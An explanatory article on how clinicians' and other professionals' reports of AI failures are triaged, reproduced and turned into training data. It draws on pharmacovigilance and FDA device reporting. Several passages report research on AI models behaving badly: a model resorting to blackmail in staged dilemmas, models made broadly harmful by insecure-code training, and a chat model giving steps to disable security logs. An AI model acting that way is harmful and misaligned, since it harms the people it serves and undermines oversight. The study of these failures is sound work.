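# How professionals' reports of AI failures reach model training

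## From a reported failure to a changed model

Doctors, nurses, pharmacists, programmers and other professionals use large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write text, for parts of their daily work. Some of the output is wrong, and the person using it is often the first who could notice. In a practitioner report, someone who uses an AI system for professional work records an output they judged wrong or unsafe. These reports reach developers through adverse-event reports, hospital incident systems, paid expert review, corrections to drafts, rating buttons and bounties for reported flaws. Most of the documented cases are medical, because medicine has the oldest reporting systems and the most published data.

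In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacist asks a model for the dose of a drug for an elderly patient. The patient's kidneys are failing, and because the kidneys clear this drug from the blood, repeated standard doses would build up to a toxic level. The model recommends the standard dose. The pharmacist notices the error, lowers the dose, and reports a near miss, which is an error caught before it did harm.

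### Capture and triage

A complaint that "the AI got the dose wrong" gives an engineer almost nothing to work with. The report should include the exact prompt, the full output and the context: the model version, the standing instructions the hospital's software adds before every question, any documents the software retrieved, and the laboratory values it passed to the model. Roustan and Bastardot (2025), in *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models*, warn that omitting one simple patient characteristic can produce an inadequate care plan, and that the model may not ask for the missing detail. They want hospitals to run error-reporting programmes that include near misses.

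*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that uses logged failures to repair small language models. Each record contains the input, the model's output, a corrected output, a pass-or-fail verdict and the reasons for it. The pharmacist can supply all of these, but most users supply far less. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and that users rarely explain why something failed.

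Next, someone at the developer triages the report, deciding how urgent it is based on how bad the harm could be and how many people could meet the same fault. That person must also find out whether the pharmacist is right, usually by asking other pharmacists. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent reviewers, such as these pharmacists, give the same judgment on the same item. In *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026), three nurse practitioners each judged 25 simulated edits to hospital summaries. All three agreed on whether the change was reasonable practice for 22 of the edits, and on whether its clinical content matched a reference for 20 of them.

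Raw percentages like these overstate reviewers' agreement when one verdict dominates. The majority called all 25 edits reasonable, so reviewers who ticked "reasonable" without reading would have agreed every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two pharmacists each call 90% of doses safe, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33.

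### Reproduction and diagnosis

An engineer now reruns the prompt in its original context. Roustan and Bastardot point out that the same question can get considerably different answers on different occasions, so one rerun is weak evidence. If the model repeats the error and gives the standard dose in six of 20 reruns, a single rerun would have had a 70% chance of missing the error, and the engineer might have dropped the report.

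Programmers' complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, show how hard this stage can be. In March 2026 the company began investigating reports that the tool had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, staff at first struggled to distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. The company eventually found three causes: it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, and a new instruction had capped the length of answers. All three were in the product around the model, and fixing them required no retraining.

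The pharmacist's case has a similar range of possible causes. The hospital's software may never have passed on the kidney result, or it may have looked up an old dosing table. Atreja and colleagues' system groups failures into clusters and labels each cluster as fixable by training or as external. The label matters because if the kidney result was missing, training the model to give the lower dose would teach it to guess. Training on clinicians' corrections to notes carries the same risk.

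If the model had the kidney result and didn't use it, the engineer still needs to know whether it lacks the dosing rule or fails to apply it. Asking for the rule directly, without a patient, helps to separate the two. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *Agaram 2.5B*, ran a similar test on their Tamil chat model. They took 26 everyday facts that it had got wrong in conversation and gave them as multiple-choice questions to the underlying model, before any chat training. For 14 of them, the underlying model ranked the right option highest in most trials, which suggests that a model can hold a fact and still fail to produce it in conversation.

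### Widening the case and writing the test

One prompt about one patient is a weak basis for a repair, so the developer writes a set of similar prompts that vary the drug, the wording, the measure of kidney function and its place in the patient's record. The instructions for generating examples in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) provide a useful standard. They require each new example to share the mechanism of the original failure without copying or merely paraphrasing the original example.

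The family of test cases also needs patients with healthy kidneys, for whom the standard dose is correct. Without them, the test would reward a model that cuts every dose. Anthropic faced the same problem when it built tests for web search in its chat product. Testing only whether a model searches when it should can produce a model that searches for almost everything, so the team also had to test cases where it shouldn't search.

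The developer keeps part of the prompt family out of training and uses it as a regression test, a test built from a past failure and rerun on each new version of a model. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and counts a task as good if two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. This applies the idea of inter-rater agreement before the test is built. A model should pass nearly all of its regression tests, and do so repeatedly. A model that gets a task right 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of getting it right three times in a row.

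### The remedies

The developer can change either the software around the model or the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Parameter changes usually happen during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from general text, when the developer trains it to behave as intended. Any data that changes parameters is a training signal.

| Remedy | In the pharmacist's case | Alters parameters? |
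|---|---|---|
| System instructions | A standing order to check kidney function before giving any dose | No |
| Retrieval sources | A current dosing table, which the software looks up and adds to the prompt | No |
| Output filter | A separate check that holds back doses for patients with poor kidney function until a person confirms them | No |
| Example answers | Prompts with correct answers for the model to imitate | Yes |
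| Preference pairs | Two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better | Yes |
| Rubric scores | Points for each criterion an answer meets, which then serve as a reward in training | Yes, unless the developer uses them only for testing |

A rubric is a list of criteria with points that a person or another model uses to grade an answer. Physicians wrote such criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench.

The first three remedies are quick and easy to reverse, but they protect only the product that contains them. A second hospital that used the same model through other software would still get the standard dose. These remedies can also have side effects. Anthropic saw no problem during several weeks of internal testing of the length limit it added to Claude Code, but a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

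### Training on the pharmacist's two answers

The pharmacist's report already contains a preference pair. The prompt includes the patient's kidney function, and the better answer gives the reduced dose while the worse answer gives the standard one.

One way to use the pair is through a reward model, a model that developers train on human judgments to score answers, and whose scores then steer the training of the language model. Write r(x, better) and r(x, worse) for its scores. Training reduces this quantity, the loss:

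loss = −log σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its output is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a human would choose the better answer. Suppose the reward model initially scores the fluent standard-dose answer at 1.0 and the reduced-dose answer at 0.2. The difference is −0.8, so σ gives 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. If training moves the scores to −0.4 and 1.6, the difference becomes 2, σ gives 0.88, and the loss falls to 0.13. In a further round of training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the language model's parameters change to make high-scoring answers more likely. The pharmacist's verdict therefore affects the language model indirectly, through a reward model trained on thousands of other verdicts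 as well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, omits the reward model and trains the language model on the pair itself:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(better | x) / π_ref(better | x)) − log(π(worse | x) / π_ref(worse | x))])

The term π(better | x) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the text of the better answer, given the prompt x. π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the model made before this training. β is a positive number, such as 0.1. The smaller it is, the further the model can move from the frozen copy before the loss levels off. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training makes the reduced-dose answer four times as likely as before and the standard-dose answer half as likely, the bracket equals log 8, or 2.08. With β at 0.1,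 the loss is then 0.59.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. It would be the same if the reduced-dose answer became half as likely and the standard-dose answer one-sixteenth as likely, but then some third answer, possibly also wrong, would have become more likely. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which prolonged DPO training did lower the probability of even the desired outputs. The regression test therefore still needs to be rerun when the loss has fallen.

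Developers can also use preference pairs without changing a model's parameters. *Towards Spec Learning* (2026) describes a method that turns 10 to 50 pairs into written instructions. On average across seven datasets, a judge model preferred answers written under these instructions to those of DPO-trained models in 58% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the number of pairs. Results varied by dataset, and on one set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, DPO won at five of the six sample sizes tried.

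### How many examples a correction takes

Neither formula contains anything about kidneys. The pharmacist's pair fits the rule "reduce this dose when the kidneys are failing", but it fits "reduce every dose", "write longer answers" and "when this exact prompt arrives, produce this exact text" just as well. A model that learned the last rule would have memorised the fix, so it would pass if the pharmacist tried the prompt again and fail when a colleague asked about another drug. If the behaviour has been corrected, it holds on prompts that were absent from training, and the model still gives the standard dose where that is right. One report rarely provides enough evidence to distinguish these rules, which is the main reason it rarely suffices as training data.

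*Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (2025) gives a rough figure for how many training examples it might take to correct a fault like the pharmacist's. It tested whether models notice that the time for an action has passed. Two models recommended the action in every scenario, much as a model might recommend the usual dose without checking the kidneys. Training on 200 varied examples from five subject areas improved four models, but another, Phi-3, lost 25 percentage points. Atreja and colleagues report a similar scale from practice, with 100 to 200 examples for sorting and extraction tasks and 500 to 3,000 for tasks that involve writing text.

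The variety of training examples seems to matter more than their number. In *AutoSFT* (2026), an automated agent was training a model to follow instructions to repeat text. It traced the errors to 792 training examples built on one template, and replaced about 12% of the training text with 2,752 examples that varied in wording and order. The success rate rose from 39% to 74%. In a separate run, the agent nearly doubled the examples of a single template, from 500 to 974, and the success rate rose only from 23.8% to 25.0%. The runs also differed in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but the difference in improvement is very large.

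Kumaresan and colleagues had less success. Their chat model gave a user steps for turning off the security logs on an office laptop, and it still did so after training that included 47 examples of refusing that request. The training did improve targeted items, such as a crisis helpline number that was absent from all ten test replies at one stage and later appeared in seven. On 50 everyday prompts not used in training, the average number of usable replies rose from 21.0 to 22.3, while a control model trained without the new examples scored 22.0. Fifty prompts are too few to detect a modest gain, but the results show no sign of a large one.

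*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem of the memorised fix at a much larger scale. The Anthropic researchers wanted to stop a model from taking unethical shortcuts, such as blackmail, in staged dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in very similar dilemmas cut the failure rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its values cut it to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of quite different conversations, in which the model advised a user who faced a dilemma, worked equally well on the test and better on a broader assessment. If this carries over to dosing, the pharmacist's examples should explain why failing kidneys call for a lower dose, not just state the dose.

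Much smaller figures have also been reported, but there are reasons to doubt them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that about 120 examples of secure code repaired a version of GPT-4o that training on insecure code had made broadly harmful. Undoing recent damage is probably easier than teaching a model a check it never made, and the paper cautions that its result covers only this type of fault. Rao and colleagues at first saw an equally quick repair in another model, with 40 examples, but their good answers were much longer than their bad ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid effect disappeared, so the pharmacist's corrected answers should be about as long as the wrong ones.

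### Side effects, release and reply

A model trained only on examples of reduced doses may start recommending too little of the drug for patients who need the full dose. Atreja and colleagues saw this pattern in a spam filter. Each batch of spam examples that helped it catch more spam also made it flag more legitimate messages, until they added counterexamples. Their usual training mixture is 40% to 60% correct examples, 25% to 35% near-identical inputs with a different right answer, and 10% to 20% material from the model's earlier training, to keep it from forgetting. They accept a new version only if it gets no more than two previously correct answers wrong. In a simulation on mathematics problems, with errors deliberately mixed into the logs, careful selection raised a model's score from 75.9% to 81.2%, while retraining on everything that came in lowered the same model's score from 71.6%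 to 64.7%.

Some side effects appear outside the subject of the training data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) gives an example in which 40 steps of training on insecure code made models give harmful answers to unrelated questions, whereas stopping at step 8 kept the coding result without the harm. Medical data carries the same risk. In the GPT-4o experiments, making a quarter of the health answers in a training set subtly wrong was enough to cause mild misbehaviour on other subjects. If a pharmacist's correction is wrong and is turned into hundreds of examples, it could do more damage than the fault it was meant to fix. This is another reason to ask a second pharmacist at the start.

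A version that passes goes first to a small share of users, so that the developer can withdraw it if new reports arrive. The pharmacist should then get a reply that names the cause, the change and the version that contains it. Anthropic did this publicly for Claude Code, with dates and version numbers, and credited the users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples. A promise to reporters can also distort a developer's decisions. Kumaresan and colleagues had told visitors to a public preview that their feedback would improve the model. They had also decided in advance to stop if a repair failed a certain test. The first repair failed it, but they cited their promise and trained another round. No version from that round met the requirements either, so the team went back to the base model and trained again on a new mixture of data.

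### Four questions for every channel

Real reporting channels carry out some of these steps and skip others. They also differ in who reports and what they record. A pharmacist who checks doses all day sees different faults from a patient or a salaried reviewer, and has different reasons to speak up or stay silent. The record may be a full prompt with its context, a one-line description, or a thumbs-down.

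The third question is whether anyone has counted the uses in which the failure could have occurred. Twelve reports of wrong doses are alarming if the model answered 400 questions about patients with failing kidneys that month, but much less so if it answered 40,000. Without that count, nobody can calculate a failure rate, and a rise in reports may only mean that more pharmacists have started using the model. Even with it, the rate covers only the errors that somebody noticed and reported.

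The best evidence that the model changed is a comparison of the old and new versions on prompts that neither was trained on, with several runs of each prompt and graders who do not know which version wrote each answer. A developer's statement that it has fixed the problem is weaker evidence, and a drop in reports is weaker still, because the pharmacist may have stopped asking the model about doses.

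## Adverse-event reporting for medicines as a model for AI

Drug regulators have the longest experience of acting on professionals' complaints about a product. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) traces the American system to Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested medicine that killed more than 100 people. The deaths led Congress to pass a law in 1938 requiring evidence that a drug was safe before it could be sold. In 1962 Congress also required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

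Trials before approval cannot replace these reports. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that trials generally enrol no more than 3,000 people and leave out many of the older, younger and sicker patients who will later take the drug. A reaction that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a 74% chance of not appearing in a trial of 3,000. A developer that tests a model on a few thousand prompts can miss rare failures for the same reason.

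### What counts as a report

A doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug has caused harm can tell the manufacturer or the regulator, which turns the account into an individual case safety report. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), an international standard in force in the European Union since March 2026, requires each report to include at least an adverse event, a suspected drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. An age, sex or initials are enough to identify the patient, since the aim is to establish that a real person exists and to avoid counting that person twice. A statement such as "Twenty patients felt sick" is not a report until someone supplies details of each patient. A report of a near miss needs no patient, but whether a company has to submit one depends on regional rules.

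A drug company has 15 calendar days to report an adverse event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's official label omits it or describes something milder. The report should keep the reporter's own words and include a narrative that covers the medical history, treatment, laboratory results and outcome, ideally in the order the patient experienced the events.

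### Coding, duplicates and causes

Reporters describe the same reaction in different words, so staff code each event with a term from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), whose terms are arranged in levels from broad to fine. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) favours the second-finest level for routine screening because it did well in tests at finding real reactions and limiting false alarms. Staff may also merge two terms if someone reporting a single case could not reasonably choose between them. AI has no such shared vocabulary. One hospital might file a missed drug interaction under "omission", another under "unsafe advice" and a third under "wrong dose", and nobody would notice that the three reports describe the same fault.

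Duplicate reports cause the opposite error, overcounting. A patient and a doctor may both report the same reaction, or a doctor may report it to both the company and the regulator. Staff look for similar records and link them, but the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) states that duplicates "can never be completely excluded".

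A report records only a suspicion that a drug caused a reaction. To judge whether it did, reviewers consider the timing, the patient's illness and any other drugs. They also check whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and, in some cases, whether it returned when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge). They then rate the link as certain, probable, possible or unlikely, or mark the report as not yet classifiable or impossible to assess.

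### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators search the accumulated reports for signals. In the European Medicines Agency's *GVP Module IX*, a signal is information that suggests a new causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and is likely enough to justify checking. Large databases receive too many reports to read them all, so regulators use statistics to decide where to look. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) used the UK's database of suspected reactions to develop one of the simplest of these statistics. The PRR compares the share of a drug's reports that concern one reaction with the same share for other drugs.

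As an invented example of how this would work for AI, suppose a database holds 400 reports about model X. Of these, 40 concern missed drug interactions, where the model gave no warning that two medicines are dangerous together. Of the 3,000 reports about all other models combined, 60 concern missed drug interactions.

| | Missed interactions | Other failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | a = 40 | b = 360 | 400 |
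| All other models | c = 60 | d = 2,940 | 3,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40/400) / (60/3,000) = 0.10 / 0.02 = 5

The share of reports that concern missed interactions is five times as high for model X as for other models. Before raising an alarm, Evans and colleagues required at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared, which measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the type of failure were unrelated to the model, is about 79 here. Many regulators' systems instead use the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval, which guards against ratios based on only a few reports. The 95% interval in this example runs from about 3.4 to 7.4, so model X would raise an alarm under either rule.

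Most signals found in adverse-event reports do not reveal a new reaction. When Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 newly marketed drugs, they got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13% were probably effects of the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation. The known reactions show that the method picks up real ones. The effects of underlying disease would have a counterpart in AI, because a model that hospitals use mainly for patients on many medicines will attract reports about drug interactions however good it is.

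If further investigation supports a signal, the regulator can have the label changed, restrict the drug's use or take it off the market. European labels sort reactions by frequency, from very common (at least one patient in ten) to very rare (fewer than one in 10,000), but reports alone are not enough to determine those frequencies.

### Other ways to get a ratio of five

Model X may be no worse at catching interactions than its rivals. Suppose it missed 400 interactions, and pharmacists reported only eight of them, along with 360 other failures. The ratio would be (8/368) / 0.02, or about 1.1, which would attract no attention. Suppose a newspaper then ran a story about a patient whose interaction the model had missed, and pharmacists reported 40 of the 400 misses instead of eight. The ratio would rise to 5. A new "missed interaction" button in the hospital's software could have the same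 effect by making those reports easier to send. Heavier use could also raise the ratio. If pharmacies gave the model five times as many interactions to check, it would miss 2,000 at the same error rate, and if pharmacists still reported one in 50, the database would again receive 40 reports.

Each of these changes affects only interaction reports. If publicity or a general-purpose button multiplied every kind of report by five, 40 of the database's 1,840 reports about model X would be interaction reports, and the ratio would stay at 1.1. This is why the European Medicines Agency considers changes in the ratio less vulnerable to general publicity and changes in use than raw counts are.

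The same cancellation can hide a bad model, because one that failed five times as often as its rivals at everything would still have a ratio of 1. An improvement can also set off a false alarm. If model X had 2,000 reports, 40 of them about interactions, its ratio would be 1. If the developer then fixed the most common complaint and eliminated 1,600 of the other reports, the ratio would rise to 5, although the model handled interactions exactly as before.

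*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* therefore warns against using such ratios to infer causes, calculate how often a reaction occurs or rank drugs by risk. For medicines, the missing denominator is the number of patients who took the drug, which regulators do not know and would find hard to recover. AI developers are better placed, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can estimate, for example, how many of last month's prompts were about drug interactions. The company may not want to publish that figure, however, and Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of such usage data as an unresolved problem for any AI reporting system.

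### The reports nobody files

In the invented example, pharmacists reported one missed interaction in 50, which is slightly low even for medicine. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), the standard systematic review, pooled 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had not been reported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so 40 reports might represent anywhere from about 220 to 2,000 reactions.

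Doctors do not reliably report even the most serious drug reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones, but in five hospital studies it was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national monitoring programme.

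Recent Swiss results are similar, although Swiss law obliges health professionals to report serious reactions. Earlier studies found that Swiss hospitals reported only 3% to 12% of the admissions caused by drugs. In *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*, Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026) searched the diagnosis codes of four hospitals for signs of drug reactions instead of waiting for doctors to report them. They read 814 patient records, then confirmed and reported 200 cases from the second half of 2023. The same hospitals had previously sent about 18 reports a year. The median time was one minute to screen a record and eight minutes to prepare and send a report.

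A regulator who saw only the totals might have concluded that medicines in central Switzerland had suddenly become dangerous. The study also suggests a remedy for AI. A hospital that keeps its prompts and outputs could search them for likely failures, such as recommendations a pharmacist overrode, without relying on anyone to fill in a form.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 studies of why professionals don't report adverse reactions. Ignorance of what to report, or how, appeared in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which includes lack of time, in 85%. Because these are percentages of studies rather than of professionals, they can make a common obstacle look minor. Only a third of the studies mentioned that the reporting form was unavailable, but in those studies an average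 of 37% of respondents gave that reason, close to the 38% who cited ignorance in the studies that mentioned it. An average of 20% cited fear of legal trouble. Training increased reporting, but the effect faded, and the reviewers found little change since their previous review in 2009.

AI failures can also be harder to notice than drug reactions, which usually give the patient a symptom. A pharmacist who gets a fluent wrong answer may have no reason to suspect it.

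### Proposals for AI

In 2021 Embi proposed the word algorithmovigilance for monitoring algorithms' adverse effects in healthcare, by analogy with pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines. Balendran and colleagues develop the idea by applying five features of drug monitoring to algorithms.

| Feature | For drugs | Proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Studies in larger and more varied groups of patients, with periodic safety reports | Tests on data from later dates, other hospitals and other clinical settings, and studies of how the system affects staff and patients |
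| Case reports | Anyone can report; the record includes the dose and batch number | Anyone can report; the record includes the software version, the data processing and the events that led to the error |
| Standard terms | MedDRA and a common report format | Shared terms for data, models and measures of performance |
| Causality | Stopping or restarting the drug, and checking for other drugs | Rerunning the case under the same and altered conditions, and testing what each component contributed |
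| Sharing what is learned | Labels that list reactions by frequency, and leaflets for patients | Similar documents for staff and patients, and a public database of incidents |

Balendran and colleagues argue that current monitoring puts too much weight on detecting faults and too little on correcting them, so a hospital may simply switch a system off and disrupt the work that depended on it. In some cases, they propose that the developer retrain the system and check that the new version does no worse on existing data, much like a regression test. They present these as concepts to adapt and do not claim to have tried them.

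Gailmard and colleagues write about AI in general and concentrate on the rules of a government scheme. Anyone who designs one has six things to specify:

- the events that people must report, and those they may report
- the contents of a report and the way to submit it
- who has a duty to report, and who may volunteer
- the deadline
- who receives the information and how they use it
- the penalties and protections that encourage people to comply

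Gailmard and colleagues propose a tiered scheme. Reporting would at first be mandatory only for narrowly defined, severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and voluntary for lesser harms. The main developers would have the duty to report, while users could do so voluntarily. The FDA's reporting programme for medical devices already divides duties in a similar way. Gailmard and colleagues start narrow because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with trivial reports, although they admit that a narrow scheme might use scarce resources on speculative harms. Another drawback affects professionals who use AI. A pharmacist who catches a wrong dose before it reaches the patient would be reporting a minor event voluntarily, and judging by the drug figures, most such events would probably go unreported.

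Gailmard and colleagues' best example of a voluntary scheme that works comes from aviation. Pilots and others can report incidents and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The scheme protects them from civil liability and from FAA penalties such as the suspension of a pilot's certificate, and the public sees only anonymised reports. Gailmard and colleagues credit this approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture. They also suggest offering pooled industry data, comparisons with peers or technical help as rewards to companies that report.

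Immunity alone is unlikely to be enough to get professionals to report AI failures. According to Gailmard and colleagues, American health professionals who volunteer drug reports have protection from civil liability, yet drug reactions still go unreported on a huge scale. Doctors and pharmacists cite ignorance and missing forms about twice as often as legal fears. For most professionals who use AI, a clear rule about what to report and a form in the software they already have open would probably achieve more than immunity. Immunity might matter more to a doctor who acted on a wrong answer and harmed a patient, because reporting honestly would mean admitting their part in the harm.

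### Where a model differs from a drug

Reports about a drug can accumulate for decades because its active ingredient stays the same, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Suppose model X's 400 reports are split equally among four versions. If the first three versions have two interaction reports each and the latest has 34, the pooled ratio is still 5, but the ratio for the latest version is 17. After the developer withdraws that version, the pooled ratio will still signal a fault that no longer exists. Drug regulators have a milder form of this problem with faulty batches, which is one reason reports include batch numbers. AI reports need version numbers for the same reason, for both the model and the software around it.

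The two systems also lead to different remedies. Drug reports result in warnings, restrictions or withdrawal, not a redesigned molecule. To issue a warning, a regulator needs to know that the reaction happened and that the drug probably caused it. A hospital pharmacist's signed report that model X missed a drug interaction in an 80-year-old woman would meet all four minimum criteria for a drug report, but an engineer could do almost nothing with it without the prompt and the output. The 15-day rule also transfers badly, because it depends on a label that lists known reactions, and a general-purpose model has no such list for each of its thousands of uses.

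Software security may be a closer match for AI than medicine is, because its reports lead to repairs. Gailmard and colleagues describe a pilot programme in which the US cybersecurity agency warned more than 7,600 organisations about weaknesses in their systems, leading to the mitigation of over three million vulnerabilities.

Engineers can often rerun an AI failure, which is AI's main advantage over medicines in this comparison. Giving a patient a suspected drug again may be dangerous, and the patient's body will have changed in the meantime, whereas engineers can safely rerun the same stored prompt on the same model version. They can therefore confirm a fault from a single good report, where drug regulators would need many. Reruns do not show how often the fault occurs in practice or whether pharmacists usually catch it, so report counts still matter for deciding which faults to repair first.

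Those counts depend on someone recognising that several reports describe the same thing. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of accounts of harm or near-harm involving AI, mostly from the press, research papers and official investigations. It relies on human editors to link each new report to an incident. In one case, a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear repellent. Headlines differed on the toll, with 54 workers treated in one and 24 sent to hospital in another, and an editor had to recognise that both described the same accident.

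Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025), in *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, built a program that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report. It converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and kept 475 of the reports for testing. The right incident was among the program's top three suggestions for 98.2% of the test reports, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search. When the program saw only titles, its success rate fell to 77.2%, which is another reason to ask reporters to write more than one line.

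Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the result does not show whether the program could recognise a new incident. Russo and colleagues have not yet tried the program in the editors' daily work. Practitioners' reports would also be harder to match than news stories. Stories about the same accident share a company, a place and a date, but reports from two pharmacists in different cities who run into the same fault in model X share none of these and may not even mention the same drugs. Grouping them requires matching the cause of the failure, which Russo and colleagues acknowledge a comparison of texts may miss.

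## AI medical devices in the FDA's device-report database

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats patients, and it keeps a separate database for device problems, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). The reporting rules date from when most devices were hardware, such as stents and hip implants. The number of AI devices with FDA authorisation grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Most are narrow tools for tasks such as reading scans. The system usually does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults, because its developer does not market it as a medical device.

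### Who reports, and what

Manufacturers, importers and "user facilities", such as hospitals and nursing homes, have a legal duty to report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for manufacturers. A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five if it must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. Each report goes into the database under one of three event types: malfunction, injury or death.

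Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but don't have to report malfunctions. Doctors, nurses and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA also runs MedSun, a network of more than 300 clinical facilities that send in device reports through a secure online system (FDA, 2026).

Suppose a radiologist uses software that flags bleeding in the brain. The software misses a bleed, but the radiologist spots it and the patient is unharmed. The hospital has no duty to report this near miss, so nobody else will hear about it unless the radiologist reports it. If the radiologist complains to the manufacturer, the company must decide whether a repeat would be likely to cause serious injury.

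Practitioners write few of the reports. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of how AI failures reach patients, draws on a set of 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 about machine-learning devices. Manufacturers submitted 241 of these, user facilities 11, and volunteers 14. A doctor's account of a failure therefore usually reaches the database through a report written by the device's manufacturer.

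### What 943 reports contain

Babic and colleagues studied 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023, and linked them to 943 reports from the same period. Clearance, or the 510(k) route, requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Two products account for 63% of the reports. One is a bioMérieux laboratory system that identifies bacteria and other microbes (319 reports), and the other is DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which people use at home with a phone app (275). Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown by product type, in which the four most-reported types make up only 82%. On either count, a few products account for most of the reports, but without data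 on how much each product is used, this does not show that they are worse than others. Their makers may simply report more diligently.

Of the 943 reports, 91% are classed as malfunctions and 9% as injuries. For other devices, 77% of reports are classed as malfunctions. Two of the 943 are classed as deaths, both of Dario monitor users, and both classifications appear to be wrong. A woman reported her husband's death but later made clear that it was unrelated to the device. The other user had many health problems, and nothing suggested that the monitor was involved.

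Many reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% may be too high, because Babic and colleagues' counts for that field (509 blank and 101 marked "No information") come to 65%. Even at 65%, nobody can tell for most reports whether a clinician or a customer judged the output to be wrong. Manufacturers sometimes tried to fill the gaps and failed. DarioHealth reported that one user had refused to troubleshoot with its staff, and another report records several attempts to reach a user who never replied.

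### How often the algorithm is at fault

A report about an AI device may not concern its AI. Of the 266 reports, 25 (9%) involved an algorithm that processed its input wrongly, for example by miscalculating blood flow in the heart or recommending too much insulin. Another 82% involved problems in capturing the data, most of them mechanical, such as a scanner arm moving without a command, a part breaking, or a scan stopping halfway. Of the 266 reports, 184 were about a single model of mammography machine. If those are excluded, the share involving algorithm errors could be as high as 30%.

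In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports. They judged that 108 (25%) might be related to AI and that 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell. The share that might be related to AI is therefore between 25% and 60%, depending on how many of the unclear reports are counted.

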